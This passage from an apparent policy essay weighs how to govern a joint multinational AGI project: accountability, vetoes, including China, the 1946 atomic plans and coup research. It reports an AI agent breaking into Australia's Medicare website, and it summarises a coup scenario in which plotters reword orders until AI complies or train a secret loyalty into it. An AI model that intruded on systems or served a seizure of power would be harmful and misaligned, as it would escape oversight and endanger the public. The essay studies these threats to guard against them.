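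| Legal | Courts punish or restrain | Lost if the treaty grants immunity | Works if a case can reach a court |
| Market | Customers and investors go elsewhere | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |
| Peer | Similar organisations stop cooperating | Lost | Mostly lost |
| Reputational | Public disapproval costs support and prestige | Weak | Stronger at home, where voters can act on it |

Fiscal accountability weakens gradually as a joint project earns more of its own income. Suppose one member provides 20 per cent of government contributions. If those contributions cover the whole budget, the member can cut the budget by 20 per cent by stopping its payments. If sales of AI services cover 80 per cent of the costs, it can cut only 4 per cent. Once sales cover everything, the project might start paying dividends, and a government that relied on them would lose money by confronting the project. Grant and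 Keohane observe that autocracies which finance themselves, such as North Korea, are very hard to hold accountable. Whatever its founders intended, a joint project with its own income would be hard to hold accountable for the same reason.

Whether courts could hold a joint AGI project accountable would depend on its founding treaty. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and about 10,000 people died in the epidemic. Victims sued the UN in New York, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because a treaty gives the UN immunity. An AGI project would have a better reason than the UN to want immunity, since without it the American government could end up giving the project orders. But immunity would also stop German or American courts from protecting people the project had harmed. The treaty could create a court for the project, as the EU's treaties did for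 the EU. That court would need the right to inspect the AI, and judges whom no single member could replace.

Superhuman AI would weaken supervision more than it would weaken other checks. The World Bank's inspection panel checks whether staff follow the bank's policies, and a competent accountant or engineer can understand its findings. A board supervising superhuman AI would need AI of its own to check the project's claims, and if the project had a monopoly, it would be the only supplier. The board could still dismiss the director, as long as the AI then obeyed the successor.

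Members of a joint project also have to bargain with each other before they can act. The table omits this restraint because Grant and Keohane don't count it as accountability. Bargaining works in advance, so it would still help when punishment came too late, and it doesn't depend on who pays for the project. It fails when the members all want the same thing, as Grant and Keohane warn in their discussion of networks of officials from different countries.

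A joint project with well-written voting rules has the better check before a decision is made, at least when the board must vote on it and informal influence hasn't already settled the outcome. The United States has the better checks afterwards, because its judges, journalists and opposition politicians don't need the government's permission to object. Those checks might stop 78 per cent of attempts at today's pace, but they look too slow to do so during an intelligence explosion.

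### Who is protected?

Dahl's *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) argued that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Such bodies are bureaucratic and remote from the institutions through which people govern themselves at home, and ordinary citizens take little part in them. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism* (1999), printed in the same book, adds that their members usually differ vastly in population and are not all democracies, so it isn't clear what democratic government would mean for them.

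Dahl's objection gives Americans a good reason to prefer their own institutions. It is much weaker for everybody else, because people who can't vote in American elections have no democratic control over an American national project. The American constitution also does little to protect them. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the constitution's ban on unreasonable searches did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican citizen's home in Mexico. In 2020 the court said that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the constitution. A president could therefore use a national project to spy on tens of millions of Brazilians in Brazil without violating it.

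Grant and Keohane point out that democratic accountability can even make foreigners worse off, as when voters reward their government for taking advantage of another country. If racing to win also weakens democracy at home, as Katzke and Futerman fear, Americans might eventually have as little control over their government as foreigners do.

A country that depends on another country's AI can have little say over the company that makes it, as an incident this year showed. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australia could complain, but it had no seat on any body that supervised the company.

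Forethought's plan for a joint project has nine founding countries, including Australia. Together they have about 760 million people, or 9 per cent of the world's population, compared with 4 per cent for the United States alone. The plan would more than double the number of people whose governments have a real say, but would still leave out about nine people in ten.

Citizens of the smaller founders would have only an indirect voice. A British voter who disliked how Britain had voted on the board could vote against the government at the next election, but that election would also be about taxes and hospitals, and the board's votes might be secret. Denmark partly solves this problem in EU affairs by requiring ministers to get a mandate from a parliamentary committee before they negotiate on important matters in Brussels. If the founders of a joint project did the same, their parliaments could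 constrain their governments' positions in advance instead of only objecting afterwards.

National courts could also restrain their own government's part in the project. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's central bank must stop taking part in a European bond-buying programme unless the European Central Bank justified it within three months. A joint project of nine democracies would involve nine parliaments and nine sets of courts, many of them beyond the American president's reach. These national checks seem a better argument for a joint project than any promise of democracy within it. The argument fails if the treaty keeps the project's decisions secret from those parliaments and courts.

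Americans can have both constitutional and international checks. They would keep Congress and the Supreme Court as protection against their own government and gain eight foreign governments that might notice an abuse. They would be worse off if the treaty gave the project immunity from American courts, or if the president made the agreement without asking the Senate, which must approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds majority.

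### Audits and outside evaluators

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes several checks inside an American national project. A board of technical experts, given its authority by an act of Congress, would have to approve the training of new models and any expansion of what they may do. Internal auditors would examine how the project manages risk. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage. Engineers could raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and each objection would have to be resolved.

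Technical staff would report to the leadership every few months, and also whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities or effective computing power grew by a certain factor. When the paper appeared, OpenAI tested its models at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold one. If effective computing power rose 100,000-fold in a year, reporting at every doubling would produce about 17 reports, and reporting at every sixfold increase about six. For emergencies, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, the system American intelligence agencies use for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

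These measures would help stop a reckless manager, and perhaps an engineer training a secret loyalty into the AI, but they would do less against a president. Reports on dangerous abilities would go to the board, selected officials in the executive branch, and the audit and risk teams, who are all inside the project or the administration. The expert board would be a stronger check on a president than the other measures, because it would decide in advance and have its own legal authority. Congress could strengthen the expert board by making its members hard to dismiss and by sending the same reports to a congressional committee.

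The outside evaluators whom Leicht favours could undermine the intelligence agencies' case for doing everything in secret if they were better than the agencies at testing AI. Leicht also likes the idea of an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but doesn't regulate airlines. Leicht thinks Congress should pass even an imperfect law soon, because laws written in a panic tend to give the executive more power. The example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

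### A citizens' assembly for the whole world

None of these remedies gives foreigners a say. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think rivals would hold back if they trusted each other to do the same. For that, rivals need evidence that the others are holding back, from a source they all believe, but they don't need an authority over them. Evaluators whom the companies choose can't be that source for a rival company, let alone a rival state.

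An assembly of 1,000 people drawn at random from the world's population would have about 42 Americans and 180 Indians. In Forethought's joint project, the United States has 52 per cent of the votes and India has at most about 1 per cent.

A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had described how to start quickly. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and AI would turn the answers into a draft within months. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could approve, change or replace the text. Parts of this have worked before. In 2025 Anthropic used AI to interview nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week, and in 2022 Meta brought together almost 6,500 people from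 32 countries for online discussions.

Landemore admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, since it would reach only people who use these products. The models that summarise the answers can also be biased. *The Economist* compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that their responses often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person. A company could influence the result without anyone noticing, which is a serious problem if the purpose is to limit the power of AI companies.

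The assembly's main weakness is that it can't punish anyone. Landemore compares the final text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces, though governments face some consequences for ignoring it. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research and to chips. This threat could work while several countries and companies compete. But a joint project with a monopoly would control the research and most of the chips itself, so the threat would work only against outsiders.

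The assembly might be more useful with a narrower task. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits on emergency powers in advance, and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Governments could then attach consequences to its judgements. For example, if members of a joint project can switch off its computers, the treaty might normally require three of them to act together, but let one act alone if the assembly had found that the project was breaking the limits. For an American national project, Congress would have to write the assembly's limits into law, and the president could veto the bill.

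## What if authoritarian states share control?

Forethought's plan for a joint project has nine founding countries, all of them democracies. China, which has the closest foreign rivals to American developers, could join later but would not help write the treaty. Other supporters of cooperation want to include China from the start because they think a project without it would intensify the race. Admitting China would make it harder for an American president to misuse the project, but it would give influence to a government that already uses technology to suppress dissent.

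### The case for admitting only democracies

Forethought thinks that few democratic leaders want to become autocrats, and it expects democracies to reflect more on moral questions and to compromise more. It also doubts that the United States would accept a project that represented the whole world. Pushing for one might lead the Americans to build AGI alone.

In a footnote to its note on world government, Forethought supposes that the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses. If *n* democratic leaders would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the risk is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 per cent for four leaders. If one of the four is already a dictator, the risk rises to 0.8 per cent, because it then depends only on the other three.

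This formula leaves out the need for would-be dictators to agree on who will rule. Xi Jinping and an American president with similar ambitions might both threaten their own citizens, but neither would want the other to control the strongest AI.

The argument that Forethought itself ranks as its most controversial is that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of being governed by the military or by a strong leader. In the eight surveyed countries most likely to join a joint project, the figure was 31 per cent. (These are the nine proposed founders without New Zealand.)

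### Does the survey support this?

The figures almost certainly come from a 2023 survey that asked the same questions in the same countries, described in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew counted everyone who approved of at least one of the two systems as supporters. Support ranged from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India.

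Pew's summary figure for all 24 countries is a median of 31 per cent, which counts Sweden as much as India. Forethought may have got 64 per cent by weighting the countries by population. India has about 40 per cent of the people in the 24 countries, so it would contribute about 35 of the 64 points. Without India, the weighted average would be about 49 per cent. Weighting by population makes sense for a world government in which everyone has one vote, but less for a board on which governments vote.

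A bigger problem is that Pew didn't survey China or Russia. All 24 countries it did survey have at least some elements of representative democracy, so the results can't be used to compare democracies with dictatorships. Taken literally, the results are a reason not to admit India, which many people would want in a coalition of democracies.

The answers are also weak evidence of what people would choose. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports that majorities in every country also called representative democracy a good system, with a median of 77 per cent. In an extreme case from an earlier survey, 70 per cent of people in Vietnam approved of military rule and 87 per cent approved of representative democracy (Gramlich 2017, *How People around the World View Different Political Systems*). When Pew asked people in 2023 how to improve their democracy,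 almost nobody proposed replacing it.

The survey does offer Forethought some support, because approval of a strong leader was lower in countries that research organisations rate as healthier democracies. But the United States, which Forethought would give 52 per cent of the votes, is partly an exception. It was the richest country surveyed, yet 26 per cent of Americans approved of a strong leader and 15 per cent of military rule, higher than in half the other countries, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

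The argument about leaders' motives is therefore better than the one about public opinion, because governments would sit on the board. If a government has already abolished free elections, that is a much clearer warning than a poll result.

### The case for including China

China might see a project of American allies as much like an American project. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, China and Russia would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. The two states might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a limited strike.

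Katzke and Futerman think a country could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or believed they could still win. A joint project would probably rule out all three. The nine governments' treaty would show how important they thought AGI was, they could hardly found the project in secret, and Forethought wants it to be decisively ahead of its competitors.

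Excluding China would also leave its developers free to continue working on AGI. Members could stop trading AI products and chips with China, but they couldn't make it obey a ban it hadn't signed. They would no longer compete with each other, but they would still be competing with China, and ending that competition was a large part of the reason to cooperate.

A Chinese rival has some value for people who mainly fear a monopoly, because China might still have systems strong enough to resist the project's members if they abused their AI. Including China would make the project safer from attack but would remove its only large competitor. To make up for that loss, the project would have to give China at least as much power to stop an abuse as it had outside.

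The case for inclusion is much stronger for some authoritarian states than for others. China could build a rival AI, and Russia could attack data centres with nuclear weapons. Venezuela can do neither, so the risks of excluding it are small.

### What Chinese officials and scholars want

Chinese officials have mostly asked for common rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In April 2026 Li Song, an ambassador to the UN in Vienna, said in a speech that China supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026).

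Three months later China founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Brazil and Indonesia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. But the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

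Chinese writers object to technology groups that exclude China. Liao Fan, who directs an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in September that exclusive technology blocs split supply chains and fragment innovation. ChinaTechNews.com's *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) presents Liao's article as a demand from Beijing, but it is one scholar's view, published in a state-run newspaper. In November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called Pax Silica, an American-led group on the AI supply chain, an "exclusive small circle". A joint project of nine democracies would probably draw the same criticism.

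The American government isn't offering to share control either. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two governments did agree on some narrower measures in September, when they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls these the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and channel, while the Chinese version uses "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

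The dialogue would also involve sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US treasury secretary said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

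None of this gives either country a say in what the other's AI does. The Chinese statements also contain no request for a jointly owned AGI project. They show that China wants a role in writing the rules, but they are poor evidence that it would stop its own frontier training in return for a seat on a board.

### The atomic plans of 1946

The United States once offered to share control of a decisive technology with its main rival. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan by a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The advisers included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

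The Acheson–Lilienthal plan proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. The advisers who drafted the plan thought that inspectors could not reliably police national plants, because a government could switch a legal plant to making bomb material. If the authority alone could own such plants, any national plant would be a sign of cheating. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory.

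Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN that June, added punishments for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as the control system came into operation.

The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. Soviet diplomats objected that the authority would interfere in their economy and that the United States could count on a majority in the UN. Under the American timetable, the Soviet Union would also have had to reveal its uranium deposits and factories while the United States still had bombs. On 30 December, five days after the first Soviet reactor started up, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the main American proposals by ten votes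 to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not go into effect without Soviet consent.

Historians dispute whether a better offer could have worked. Some blame Baruch for turning a serious proposal into one that Stalin was bound to reject. Barton Bernstein's *The Quest for Security* (1974) argues that neither government would take the risks that the other required. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives more weight to Stalin's determination to have his own bomb, which a friendlier American approach would not have changed. I find Holloway's view more convincing than the idea that Baruch's wording caused the rejection, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, long before Baruch spoke.

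Under the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy, a government that seized an atomic plant would still have needed months to make bombs, which would have given others time to respond. AI would lack this safeguard, because a government that seized a data centre with the model weights inside could use the AI the same day, unless someone else could switch it off.

Forethought's plan would offer China a position much like the one the Soviet Union refused. China would have to stop its own frontier training and accept inspection, while the United States kept a majority of the votes. If China bought every share offered to later members, it would have about 24 per cent of the project, including its free share as a country in good standing. It would still need allies with more than another 9 per cent to block a major decision.

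### A vote, a veto, the weights or the use of the AI

Admitting a country to a joint project can mean giving it a vote, a veto, a copy of the model weights or permission to use the AI. A treaty can grant any of these without the others, and each affects the concentration of power differently.

| What the member gets | Seizure of the project | Repression at home | Values trained into the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
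| A vote | Matters only if the vote is close | Can help loosen the rules | Can bargain over them |
| A veto | Can block it, if the veto covers internal use | Can block rules against it | Can keep a value out |
| A copy of the weights | Can resist with its own AI | Can remove the safeguards | Can retrain its copy |
| Use of the AI | Little effect if the project screens requests | Gets direct help | No direct say |

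A veto for China would be a strong check on an American seizure of the project. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, a major abuse gets enough support one time in 110. If China also had to agree, and would do so one time in 20, the chance would fall to one in 2,200. But its veto would not stop an abuse that every member wanted, such as tracking dissidents.

The veto would also affect the AI's values. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so China might reject a rule that the AI must discuss political history frankly. Democracies with vetoes could reject the Chinese alternative. The founders might then leave the subject out, and the contractor's engineers would decide how the AI answered. But China would be a useful ally on some values. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the AI should not be loyal to any single country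 or person, and China would have good reason to insist on that.

Giving China a complete copy of the weights would be the most dangerous option for its own citizens, because the project could no longer stop it from retraining the AI for censorship or surveillance. But it would also make a monopoly harder to abuse abroad. Under Forethought's proposal to split encrypted weights among the nine founders, six would have to agree to unlock them. A country holding part of the key would have some blocking power but couldn't run the AI alone.

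### Authoritarian members of existing organisations

Members of Interpol, the international police organisation, can misuse it without winning a vote. They can request a "red notice", which asks police around the world to find and provisionally arrest someone. Interpol's constitution forbids political activities, but Edward Lemon's *Weaponizing Interpol* (2019) describes how authoritarian governments use its systems to pursue exiles.

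A joint project that checked for misuse of its AI only afterwards could fail dissidents in the way Interpol failed Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and received asylum in Australia. In 2018 he travelled to Thailand, and Australian police told Thai police he was coming. Thai police arrested him on an Interpol red notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice within days because it broke the organisation's rules on refugees, but al-Araibi spent more than two months in jail. A joint project could fail people this way far more often, because an AI can process millions of requests a day.

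Voting can also protect states that abuse human rights. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report on China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. China did not need a veto, and several democracies, including India, Brazil and Mexico, abstained. Keeping authoritarian states in a minority within a joint AGI project would therefore not necessarily prevent a similar result.

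Membership may also help autocrats stay in power. Maria Debre's *Clubs of Autocrats* (2022) found that governments in more autocratic regional organisations were more likely to survive popular challenges such as mass protests, but were no better protected against coups. By contrast, Jon Pevehouse's *Democracy from the Outside-In?* (2002) found that regional organisations made up mainly of democracies helped countries become democratic.

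These correlations may not be causal, because governments choose which organisations to join and organisations choose whom to admit. They also concern regional bodies, which have nothing as useful to a police state as superhuman AI. But they suggest that a project with one autocracy and nine democracies would have a different effect from one in which autocracies were common. China's new organisation, which has 29 founders, has a mixed membership more like the UN's.

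### Stalemate or collusion?

If rivals with vetoes distrust each other, they may block harmless decisions along with dangerous ones. Suppose the United States and China each independently reject a fifth of harmless proposals because of unrelated quarrels. Together they would block 36 per cent of those proposals. Forethought cites the risk of stalemate in the Security Council as one reason to prefer its plan to a UN-led project.

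The harm a stalemate does depends on what happens when members disagree. If the project needs consent to train or deploy a stronger model, disagreement only delays the model. The delay may do harm if the model could cure diseases or if somebody outside the project is secretly building another, but it doesn't give any member more power. The abuse can continue, however, if members must agree before the project can stop it. In February 2022, Russia used its Security Council veto to block a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine. Baruch was right to worry about this kind of veto, even if Moscow would not accept his solution.

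Rivals can also collude when they have a common interest. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Many people think the treaty made the world safer, but it preserved an advantage for the countries that already had the weapons. The American and Chinese governments might similarly agree to keep AGI from everyone else, or to ignore each other's use of it at home.

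Governments seem more likely to collude in repression than in a seizure of the whole project. A government that helps another take permanent control loses the power to protect itself, whereas one that ignores another country's political prisoners loses very little. Distrust between rivals therefore protects governments much better than it protects ordinary people. Smaller democracies could reduce the danger of repression if they could block uses of the AI against civilians on their own, and if their parliaments could see how members were using it.

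### Giving less than full membership

Forethought would give authoritarian countries little formal power, but if they stopped frontier training, they could get the same benefits as any other outsider that did so, such as cheap but restricted access to the project's AI. In June, the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed the related idea of giving "trusted partners" access to American models, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026).

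This could be a good offer for a country that has no prospect of building AGI. It is much less attractive to China, whose free share of the equity would be about 0.9 per cent. Money also wouldn't address the fear that Katzke and Futerman describe. If Chinese leaders thought the project could disable their nuclear weapons, a dividend and a promise to respect China's sovereignty would do little to reassure them.

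Authoritarian states could also use the project's benefits for repression. The project could refuse to identify protesters from street cameras, but the same ability helps police find a lost child in a crowd, and a ministry could disguise a search for a protester as a search for a child. To guard against this, the project would have to withhold some useful services or check afterwards how the police had used the answers.

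Alternatively, China could have a veto over dangerous actions only. The veto might cover attacks on other countries' weapons and computer networks, transfers of the AI's weights, training beyond an agreed level of capability, and changes to whose orders the AI follows. China would have no vote on which company to hire or what the AI may say about politics. To be useful, the veto would have to cover use inside the project as well as public release.

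The list would need precise wording, or a government could call an AI's help to foreign journalists a dangerous use and veto it. Some uses may also be impossible to ban. Scholars at Tsinghua University's CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, think a complete ban on AI in systems that command nuclear weapons is unrealistic and recommend that the US and China agree on red lines instead. Neither country is currently keen on binding military rules. Both declined to join a recent declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

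China's written veto would mean little if the computers were in Texas and the Americans ignored it. China would also need some power to shut the computers down. If it could do so alone, it might threaten a shutdown to win a dispute over Taiwan. Requiring one other member to agree would make this blackmail harder, but China could still act with, say, Germany if an American president tried to seize the project.

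A narrow veto backed by a shared switch seems to limit concentrated power better than either full membership or benefits alone. It uses China's distrust where it is most useful, without giving China the weights or a veto over punishment for repression. But China could not judge when to use the switch unless its experts could inspect the project, and American officials would worry that the inspectors might steal the weights. The United States would also want to inspect Chinese data centres for hidden training runs, and Chinese leaders might object as strongly as Stalin did to inspectors in his uranium mines.

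## Is a multinational staff a barrier to a seizure of power?

A president who wanted to seize a joint AGI project could ignore its board but would still need people to carry out the orders. Engineers would have to change whom the AI obeys, security staff overlook the change, and guards keep foreign inspectors out. If the staff came from nine countries, some of these people might refuse. Whether enough people refused would depend on what makes people join or resist a coup, and on how many of the staff's jobs AI had already taken over.

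### Why a coup needs other people

The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts about 530 military coups and attempts since 1950. In the 1970s, roughly half of the attempts succeeded. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied why some attempts succeed and others fail, using data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants.

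Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They tried to guess who would win, because backing the loser was dangerous for them and their soldiers. Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes the definition of such a game as one in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing".

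Suppose an army has ten units. One joins a coup whatever happens, another joins once it sees one unit in revolt, another once it sees two, and so on up to nine. All ten end up joining, although only one would have revolted alone. But if the unit that needed to see one other in revolt needs to see three instead, the coup stops after the first unit, even though the army is hardly more loyal.

This is why plotters rush to the radio station and announce that they have already won. It also helps explain why the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though the top military commanders supported it. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Boris Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey, and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

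Orbach thinks Singh underrates belief and points out that seven of the eight coups Singh examined closely took place in Ghana. In February 1936 junior officers occupied central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. In Turkey in 2016 the plotters took over a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Shared loyalty can therefore help or stop a coup, depending on whom or what people are loyal to.

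Besides relying on loyalty, many rulers set up presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command, so that no single force can take over unopposed. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coups against such rulers are less likely to succeed. The data behind her later book cover 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

De Bruin also examined 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed, to see why rival forces help. The cases suggested that soldiers in a rival force had a reason to fight back, since a new regime would probably demote or disband them. This seemed to matter more than the difficulty plotters might have in coordinating with soldiers outside their own chain of command. For a joint project, this means that foreign staff are most useful if they and their governments would lose a lot from a seizure.

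In the same research, rival forces did not reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* notes that De Bruin could not rule out that rulers create such forces because they already expect a coup. Rival forces also made coup attempts more likely to turn into civil wars.

None of this gives the odds of a president seizing an AGI project. De Bruin's book is about traditional military coups, not "self-coups" by leaders already in office, and most recent coups have happened in very poor countries. The research is more useful for explaining how seizures fail. They fail when someone whose help the plotters need expects them to lose, or expects to be worse off if they win.

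### When AI does the work

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups describes how this protection could disappear inside an AI project. In its scenario, the project replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The AI then carries out legal steps towards a coup that a human engineer might have refused to take or reported. After the coup, strikes would achieve little, and the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI.

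Plotters wouldn't have to automate the whole army. If they replaced any three of the ten army units with robots that always obeyed them, the other seven would still join one after another, including the unit that had decided to wait for three. If Singh is right that people follow the side they expect to win, a partly automated army may be nearly as dangerous as a fully automated one.

AI would also remove much of the uncertainty that makes plotters hesitate. A general who sounds out a colonel about a coup risks being reported and arrested. The head of an AI project could privately test whether one copy of a model would carry out an order, reword the order until it complied, and then run a million copies that would behave in much the same way.

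The similarity between copies of a model can also help prevent a coup. If the model reliably refuses to help with one, plotters can't win over its copies one at a time with bribes or threats. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security. A multinational staff could then do the most good by checking what the AI has learned, including whether it has a secret loyalty, before it replaces them.

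### One commander or nine governments

In a national project, everyone answers to one commander under one law. The president can dismiss a reluctant manager, and prosecutors can charge an engineer who leaks. Work goes faster because colleagues have the same security clearances and can talk freely. People can still refuse orders, since American officers swear an oath to the Constitution, not the president. But anyone who refuses still lives under the government they defied.

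A Dutch engineer in a joint project could refuse an illegal order, warn the Dutch government and fly home, where American prosecutors would find it harder to reach them. The engineer would also have the kind of reason to resist that De Bruin describes, since Dutch staff would probably lose their jobs in an American takeover, and the Netherlands would probably lose its share of the project. But the Dutch government could also use the engineer to delay harmless work during a trade dispute or copy secrets.

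To avoid such problems, managers might give sensitive work only to Americans. As an invented example, suppose an abuse needs a team of ten, and each American has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it, and each foreigner a 50 per cent chance. Suppose also that people decide independently.

| Team | Chance that somebody refuses or reports (%) |
|---|---|
| Seven Americans and three foreigners | 94 |
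| Ten Americans | 65 |
| Ten Americans picked for obedience (2 per cent each) | 18 |
| Two of those Americans, with AI doing the rest | 4 |

Whoever assigns people to teams can undo most of the benefit of a mixed staff by keeping foreigners out of sensitive jobs, without dismissing any of them. A treaty that promised each member state a share of the jobs would therefore do little unless it also covered the sensitive ones, such as those that give access to training code or control of the logs.

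### Soviet staff at the United Nations

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter is meant to keep national loyalties out of the staff's work. Officials may not take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Dag Hammarskjöld was still defending this idea as secretary-general in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had reportedly said that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men".

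The Soviet government acted accordingly. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the UN Secretariat* (1985) reports that about 800 Soviet citizens worked for the UN and its agencies, and that roughly a quarter of them were intelligence officers. American intelligence agencies prepared this account of their rival, so it may exaggerate. According to the report, Moscow chose the staff and lent them to the UN on short contracts, and the Soviet mission supervised them and assessed their performance. The staff handed over their entire UN salaries and got back what a Soviet diplomat of the same rank earned, plus 10 per cent. The Soviet government made about $20 million a year from this, while other countries' contributions covered 90 per cent of the salaries.

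An oath of neutrality meant little to UN staff whose pay and careers depended on their own governments. If the members of a joint project lent it engineers on similar terms, those engineers would be similarly loyal to their governments. But they would also give their governments early warning of an abuse. The Soviet mission reviewed its citizens' UN work and so learned of many plans while it could still influence them. A government that feared an American takeover of a joint project would want this kind of information.

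A joint project could try to get the warnings without the spying by separating engineers from inspectors. It would hire its own engineers on long contracts, so that they didn't depend on their governments for promotion. Each member would send a few inspectors who openly reported home and could see the logs but not copy the model weights. This wouldn't keep spies out, but it would give honest governments less reason to use them.

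Practical control of a building can matter more than rank. In 1978, Swiss and French schoolchildren holding a mock UN assembly at the UN's Palace of Nations in Geneva voted to remove the seats of Ukraine and Byelorussia, two Soviet republics. The next morning they found the doors locked. According to the Senate committee's report, the Soviet official in charge of conference services had made the decision without consulting the palace's director. The equivalent post at a data centre would control the door passes and the power supply.

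The host country put pressure on UN staff too. In 1949 the US State Department secretly arranged to warn the secretary-general about American employees it suspected of being communists. The secretary-general later dismissed some Americans who had refused to answer investigators' questions. Matthews (1953), in *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American diplomats that Congress would probably withhold money or restrict the hiring of Americans if the UN didn't cooperate. He expected most members to accept the new policy only if they believed American support depended on it.

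Two other organisations, the IMF and the World Health Organization, would not let the FBI interview their employees or see their files, according to the National Archives' *Classification 138*, which adds that investigators found very few people with communist links. But a host country can also restrict where foreign staff travel. In the mid-1980s the United States required about 500 UN employees from six countries to stay within 25 miles of the New York headquarters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ordering Drastic Cuts in Soviet U.N. Staff*. The US government could likewise confine a joint project's foreign inspectors to their hotels.

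### German crews on NATO's radar planes

NATO's AWACS planes are a closer model for a joint project. They carry powerful radar and can direct fighter aircraft, and their multinational crews work under a single command. Germans made up about a third of the crews in the 1990s and 2000s, and the planes' home base is in Germany.

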